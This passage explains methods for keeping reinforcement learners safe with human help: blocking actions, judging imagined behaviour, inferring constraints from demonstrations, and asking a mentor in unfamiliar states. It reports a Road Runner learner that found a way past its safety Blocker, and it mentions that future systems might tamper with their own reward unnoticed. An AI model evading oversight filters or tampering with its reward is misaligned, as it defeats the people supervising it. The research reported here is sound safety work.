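| Pong | Paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Player shoots their own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Player loses a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

With no oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone reduced the number of catastrophes but never eliminated them. Even after a learner had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. This happened because the network gradually forgot dangers it no longer encountered, so the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

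In Road Runner, a learner found a way around a Blocker. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the easy first level, which earns more points than struggling through the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner discovered that it could run to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this position because it looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. At that rate, the learner would still die about 1,000 times in ten million frames.

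They estimate the human effort as

time = seconds per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed as examples

For Pong, collecting 120 examples at 0.8 seconds per decision and 166 decisions per attempted catastrophe took about four and a half hours of human time. Once the learner avoided the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 decisions, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of watching around the clock. Blocking therefore takes the most human time for rare dangers, which are also the ones a constraint list is most likely to lack. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimated time was at least a year.

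The method also works only for accidents that a last-moment correction can prevent, in environments slow enough for a person to react. All three catastrophes in the table were of this kind.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises several ways robotics researchers have since found to learn more from each intervention. ThriftyDAgger estimates novelty and risk to decide when a person should take over. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's corrections don't have to be nearly perfect. HIL-SERL stores the corrections and trains on them again later. *UniIntervene++* itself trains a second program to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. A person remains as a last safeguard and has to notice whatever the program misses.

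### Judging imagined behaviour

A person who blocks actions has to wait until the learner approaches a danger. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe a method called ReQueST, developed at Berkeley and DeepMind, that asks about dangers beforehand. It starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, trained on recorded behaviour. It then has two phases:

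1. The program uses the model to imagine behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. From these labels the program learns to predict rewards. It then imagines new behaviour and asks again, until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
2. The learner acts in the real environment, planning with the model and the predicted rewards.

The program generates four kinds of hypothetical behaviour for a person to label: the behaviour it is least certain about, the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, the behaviour with the lowest, and the behaviour that differs most from anything already labelled. The second kind exposes mistakes that the learner would otherwise act on. If the program wrongly predicts a high reward for driving into a ditch, the person sees the mistake before the robot drives into one.

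In the main safety test, the learner trained in one corner of a square map and later had to start from the opposite corner, near a trap. A program with the correct answers replaced the person. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered the trap. Methods that collected answers only about real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST learned about it because it could simulate the learner anywhere on the map, including places the learner rarely visited in training. However, a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that ReQueST reached the goal in only roughly 60 to 80 per cent of attempts.

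In these experiments, the first model was trained mostly on random actions, which can themselves be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues point out that one model can serve many tasks, so the random actions don't have to be repeated for each task, and that safe demonstrations could replace them.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried this with real people and a simulated 3D world in which the learner collects apples near a cliff edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the world while trying not to fall, and another 10 hours judging the imagined clips. They drew a curve showing how good each moment was instead of choosing labels. With simple labels, the learner barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed it eating one.

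Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard method, and all of them came from contractors' mistakes while exploring. The standard learner fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it ended up eating all three apples, while the ReQueST learner averaged two. Leaving the contractors' accidents out of the data made no significant difference to safety, so the model did not need examples of falls.

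However, the instructions told the contractors to give negative scores near the edge, and Saunders and colleagues had also chosen their catastrophes in advance. Both experiments show that people can convey a known danger without writing a formula for it, but they don't test whether people would spot a danger that nobody had thought of.

Rahtz and colleagues also note that some dangers give no warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper. Few people could explore tasks such as helicopter aerobatics safely enough to provide the data. A future system might also tamper with its own reward in ways that people watching a clip would not recognise.

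### Inferring rules from demonstrations

An expert's behaviour can reveal rules that the expert never stated. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to recover those rules, usually assuming that the reward is known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic cycle, in which the program finds the best policy under the rules inferred so far, compares it with the demonstrations, and forbids states that the policy visits but the expert avoids. It repeats this until the policy behaves like the expert.

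Suppose a delivery robot can cross a lawn for a reward of 3, take a path for 2 or drive through a pond for 0. The expert always takes the path. With no rules, the program's policy crosses the lawn, so the program forbids the lawn. The policy then takes the path, and the program stops because the policy matches the expert. It never forbids the pond, because the pond's reward is too low for the policy to choose it.

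Either a ban on the lawn alone or a ban on both the lawn and the pond would explain the demonstrations. A common way to compare such explanations is to assume that the expert chooses each permitted route with probability proportional to e^reward.

| Forbidden | Probability that the expert takes the path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% |
| Pond | 27% |
| Lawn | 88% |
| Lawn and pond | 100% |

By this measure, the best explanation is that everything the expert never did is forbidden, which would leave the robot unable to do anything new. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for each forbidden place. With a suitable penalty, only the ban on the lawn remains. If a later job offers a reward of 5 for crossing the pond, the robot will drive into it. Demonstrations mainly reveal dangerous places that the expert had an incentive to enter, and a new task can create incentives to enter others.

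The program could also explain the expert's choice with a penalty of 1.5 for crossing the lawn. But if roadworks then reduce the reward for the path to 1, the robot will cross the lawn, which still earns it 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, whereas a ban would keep it on the path. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to show why rules and penalties that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour in other situations.

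An inferred rule may also fail to work on another machine. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the method recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those in which it has already happened. For the braking car described earlier, the inferred rule would forbid driving at 20 m/s within 40 metres of an obstacle. On a wet road, where the car needs 50 metres to stop, the same rule would let it get too close to avoid a crash.

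Other recent work extends which rules a program can infer and how it uses them. *ILCL* (2025) infers logical rules about sequences of events and tests them in new environments. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's, then uses the classifier to build a safety filter. Inferring rules can require many demonstrations, so *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects informative ones. Its tests included a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm with seven joints.

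*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) describes a method that needs only safe demonstrations. The method learns a local model of the dynamics from them, makes small changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward, the expert presumably had a reason to avoid it, so the method treats it as unsafe. This reasoning is exact if the expert is optimal and the predictions are correct. If the expert merely overlooked a shortcut, the method will wrongly label it unsafe.

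On four simulated mazes, the method located unsafe areas much more accurately than an earlier one that also used data from possibly unsafe policies. The overlap between the inferred and true unsafe areas averaged 0.71 of their combined area, compared with 0.43 for the earlier method. Robots that planned with the inferred maps still spent 4 to 9 per cent of their steps in unsafe areas, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for the earlier method. Some of these steps came from the controller cutting across corners, since even robots with the true map spent up to 6 per cent of their steps in unsafe areas.

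Knowing the form of the rule in advance can help a great deal. A related method from the same work needed only one demonstration when the only unknown was the position of a boundary. It placed the boundary at −2.98 instead of −3 for one robot, but at −2.05 for another, which forbade almost a metre of safe ground.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

In the other approach, the learner decides when to ask a person for help. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment and is never reset. At any step, it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. With this help, the learner can avoid the "Heaven or Hell" problem without trying the dangerous action.

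To avoid asking every time, the learner has to reuse answers. Each state is a list of n measurements, and the distance between two states shows how similar they are. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and m(s) the mentor's action there. The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

Following advice from a nearby state s′ adds little risk. For example, if L is 0.5 and the states are 0.02 apart, reusing the advice changes the risk by at most one percentage point.

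In each state, the learner predicts what the mentor would do. It then finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the learner asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. The learner also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

The theorem concerns *regret*, the expected total reward that the mentor would have earned minus what the learner earns, when both start from the same state and go their separate ways. Over T steps, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

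T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question both approach zero. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows a sufficiently simple set of possible policies that includes the mentor's.

### How the proof works

The proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into a method for a harder one.

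The starting point is a learner that predicts the mentor's action and receives the correct action after every step. If the set of possible policies is simple, this learner makes few mistakes. The first reduction adapts it to receive the correct action only at random steps. If it receives the correct action at one step in ten, it makes at most ten times as many mistakes as the original learner would make on those steps alone.

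In the setting so far, no mistake is fatal. The second reduction adds the distance check, so the learner can choose a wrong action only near a state where the mentor chose that action. Each mistake therefore adds at most L · ε to the risk. As runs get longer, the learner uses a smaller ε and makes more mistakes, but the total risk they add falls towards zero.

A robot that never leaves its charger avoids catastrophe but earns no reward. The third reduction addresses this by using the previous guarantee, which covers many definitions of catastrophe at once, including ending up in states that the mentor would have avoided. The learner's states therefore stay close to the mentor's. If the total risk of straying is 1 per cent over a million steps, and each step earns at most 1, straying reduces expected reward by at most about 10,000. The risk shrinks as runs get longer, so the loss grows more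 slowly than the number of steps.

### Why more measurements mean more questions

A learner needs about 10 familiar states to have one within 0.1 of every point on a line of length 1, about 100 in a square with sides of that length, and about ten billion in the ten-dimensional equivalent. The table shows how this affects the growth rate. It leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't predict actual numbers of questions.

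| Measurements per state | Growth of questions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A robot with ten measurements would need help for as long as it operates. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that existing data could replace many of the requests for help.

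### When the mentor or the distance is wrong

The theorem compares the learner only with the mentor. If the mentor regularly drives into a ditch, a learner that does the same has no regret. The mentor must follow a fixed policy, so a tired person who gives different answers in the same state violates the assumptions. Kosoy showed in 2019 that, with a finite number of states, a learner can eventually do better than an imperfect mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one.

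A bad distance measure is harder to notice because the learner doesn't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot would be very different from a 3 mm one, but the distance between them based on size would be almost zero. Omitting a measurement is worse. If a rover records slope but not softness, the distance between level sand and level rock is zero, so the rover will drive onto the sand using advice the mentor gave for rock.

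The learner must be able to judge exactly how far a state is from those it has asked about, though it doesn't need L or an explicit formula for similarity. Judging this distance is much like detecting every unfamiliar situation, which remains a major open problem.

### What each kind of help costs and misses

| What people do | Published effort | Dangers it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block actions | About four hours per simple game, 110 days or more for rare dangers | Those that don't come up while the person watches, or look different later |
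| Judge imagined behaviour | 170 hours for one simulated 3D world | Those the model can't imagine or people can't recognise in a clip |
| Demonstrate the task | One run if the form of the rule is known, 50,000 recorded steps in the harder robot tests | Those that never tempted the expert |
| Answer questions | No practical test, and a number of questions that grows steeply with dimension | Those the mentor doesn't know or the distance measure ignores |

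Demonstrations are easiest to collect when experts already do the job, because recording them takes little extra time. Imagined behaviour is better when even one real accident is unacceptable and people can supply safe data for the model. Blocking suits frequent, visible dangers.

### Combining rules, return and questions

A designer can combine these kinds of help with the methods from earlier sections, starting with the cheapest check. Before each action, a delivery robot could go through these steps:

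1. Remove every action that breaks a written rule. This takes almost no time and doesn't depend on anything the robot has learned.
2. Remove actions that would make a return home too unlikely, except for steps that are meant to be final, such as handing over a parcel. The designer has to cover those with rules or a person's approval.
3. If the state is unfamiliar, stop and ask a person.
4. Act, and record the state, the action and any answer.

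The third step works only if the robot can wait safely. A delivery robot can stop on the pavement while it waits, but a car has to ask before it joins the motorway because it can't safely stop there. The designer also has to decide what happens when a person's answer conflicts with a written rule. A sensible default is to keep the rule in force until a second person has reviewed the conflict.

The guarantees of the separate methods may not hold when the methods are combined. For example, the theorem about asking for help assumes that the learner can always copy the mentor, but it can't if a rule or the return test blocks the mentor's action.

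After an accident or near miss that no rule covered, someone has to write a new rule and run it on past logs to see how many harmless actions it would have blocked. Testing the rule in imagined situations can show whether it also covers variations of the accident. People can also approve further rules drawn from inferred constraints and records of blocked actions.

If the rover gets stuck in sand, the designers can forbid it to continue when its wheels sink more than two centimetres. They should also add the softness of the ground to the measurements that define a state, so that the rover recognises soft ground as unfamiliar and asks for help. But each added measurement increases the number of questions, so they can't add everything that might matter.
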